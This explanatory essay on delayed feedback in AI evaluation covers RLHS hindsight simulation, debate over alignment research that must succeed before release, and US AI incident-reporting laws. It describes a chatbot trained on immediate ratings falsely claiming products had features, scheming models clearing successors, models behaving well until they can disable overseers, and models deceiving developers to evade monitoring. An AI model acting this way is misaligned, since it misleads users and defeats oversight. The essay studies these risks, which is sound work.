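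Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of harm that appears too slowly for trial and error. A short test could confirm that adding lead made engines run more smoothly. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the damage to people, and he points out that companies in effect ran that test by selling the fuel. *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* (2026) similarly notes that leaded petrol lowered the intelligence of a generation of children, although no single tank of it caused a measurable injury.

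Each tank purchase was therefore a low-stakes decision in the everyday sense. The total harm could still have been large, because people bought an enormous number of tanks before anyone corrected the mistake. In Christiano's formula, the delay *k* covers only retraining, since he assumes that the value of each decision is known immediately. If evaluators learn that value only after another *D* decisions, the delay is effectively *k* + *D*. In the earlier example, with 100 million decisions, raising the total delay from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound from 0.01 per decision to 1, the most a decision can lose, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

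Leaded petrol was only partly an unnoticed failure. People knew that lead was poisonous long before they put it in petrol, so they had reason to suspect harm. But somebody still had to measure the damage, trace it to the fuel and persuade companies or governments to act. Similarly, a developer might hear complaints about an AI system for years without being able to show that the system caused the harm.

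Lead also affected the minds of the people who would have to notice the problem. An AI assistant might similarly make its users gradually worse at checking what they read. This is speculative, but if it happened, each conversation would look harmless, and users' ratings would become less reliable as the damage grew.

### Showing evaluators the consequences

If evaluators miss failures because they rate conversations too early, developers could collect ratings after the consequences are known. But this is slow, and people have to receive bad advice before anyone learns that it was bad. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the consequences instead. Its method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, shows evaluators the probable consequences of a conversation before asking them to rate it.

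Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by making people too optimistic. Having people rate the advice after seeing a simulated outcome removes this incentive if the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot said about the product. For example, a customer's belief that a television has a feature then affects whether they buy it, but not whether the simulated television has the feature.

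Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that help people shop, choose restaurants or pick courses. In the shopping task, a customer chose among three products, whose features only the chatbot could see. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The score for a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

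For training, an AI model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of conversations. When it rated conversations immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the customers' true results got worse. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two options had it, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

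The researchers then recruited 200 people online to use the finished shopping chatbots. Participants looked for a product that met a given requirement, asked about its features and price, and decided whether to buy it. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

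| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Revealing one fact about the product was enough to expose the difference. This is strong evidence that when a rating is given can matter as much as who gives it. However, the 64% regret rate is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because the chatbot had learned from an AI model's ratings in a task designed to make customers depend on the chatbot.

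The benefits also extended beyond shopping. On a benchmark that tests whether models invent information, the chatbot trained with hindsight scored 0.50 on average (higher is better), compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

Even in this simple shop, hindsight revealed only some of the failures. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they would never find out if the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues saw a model learn to talk users out of booking in this way. Buyers learned whether the product was suitable, but apparently not whether a cheaper one would have done as well.

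A simulator can also leave out a consequence. If it omits the fact that a product becomes dangerous after five years, training can favour advice that leads people to buy that product. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes do no lasting damage to the chatbot's honesty, because nothing the chatbot says can change them, but the chatbot still influences what people buy. A simulator built by people who thought leaded petrol was safe would have shown the benefit of smoother engines and left out the harm from lead. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages, which are also the cases where the real outcome takes longest to appear.

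### Research that has to be right before release

Simulation and retraining both allow for some mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on aligning very capable AI may not. They contrast it with physics, where researchers propose an idea, build on it, find that it is wrong and revise it. Physicists gave up the aether only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905, but the mistake did no great harm.

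Developers trying to make AI more capable can correct mistakes quickly because they can test a model on a benchmark, see the score and change the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will take harmful actions once it is deployed, but they can't safely find out by giving a dangerous model the opportunity. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. If their judgement is too optimistic, developers may release the model before anyone discovers the mistake, which could be catastrophic if the model is sufficiently capable.

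In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, each generation of AI agents also helps to assess the next. If an assessment wrongly clears a scheming model, that model will help assess its successor. Even if no model sabotages an assessment, and each assessment had an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

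This argument is meant for a case that violates Christiano's low-stakes condition, since one decision to release a model could matter enormously. Bowkis and colleagues are fairly optimistic about keeping performance steady when conditions change, and they mention continued training on new data as a promising way to do it. They are much less optimistic about the judgements used in that training.

Christiano is more hopeful that researchers can learn about these failures in advance. He thinks they can almost certainly study reward hacking in controlled settings and measure whether their remedies work, and that the results should carry over to more dangerous behaviour. He also sees a better than even chance of being able to study models that behave well only to gain an opportunity to misbehave later. For example, researchers might see a model cheat and accept correction while its overseer is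 stronger, then find that a more capable version behaves perfectly until it can disable the overseer. He expects that leading companies would take such a demonstration seriously. He also recommends methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic.

Researchers can learn from earlier mistakes even if they have to get the first dangerous release right. A team can make a method fail a hundred times on weak models and improve it each time. This is a good reply to the claim that alignment research gets no feedback, but Bowkis and colleagues make a narrower claim. They accept that researchers can test their methods on models weaker than people, but doubt that the results will hold for stronger ones.

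The disagreement is therefore about whether the failures in the controlled setting resemble the later ones. One reason for doubt is that the detector that caught planted flaws in Wen and colleagues' study largely failed on those produced by training. A model with tools, notes and months of experience in the real world may also behave differently from the version in the laboratory. Christiano himself lists ways early study could fall short. People might see a convincing demonstration but not know how to fix the problem, or a remedy might work on human-level models and fail only once a model could outwit its human evaluators.

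*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), on the Anthropic Alignment Blog, argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment. It compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is sensible when a safeguard can detect the failure and the developer still has time to respond, but it fails if all the safeguards miss the same failures.

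### When the duty to report begins

Under California's and New York's laws on reporting AI incidents, the deadline for reporting a failure depends on when the developer learns of it. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident by what happened, such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, whether or not anybody has noticed. But the developer's 15 days to report it start only on "discovering" the incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its reporting rules, in *Section 1422* (2026), allow 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, if that is earlier. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by refusing to draw a conclusion. Neither law says how hard a developer must look for incidents. The closest requirement is that developers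 with annual revenue above $500 million publish and follow a safety framework that covers "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". California requires them to describe their approach, and *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the New York law, requires a detailed description. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents but don't need such a framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, advises companies to set up processes for identifying possible incidents, and *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in New York in May, would require minimum standards for the frameworks. Both existing laws also count it as an incident if a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But if the deception succeeds completely, the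 reporting period doesn't start, because the developer hasn't discovered the incident.
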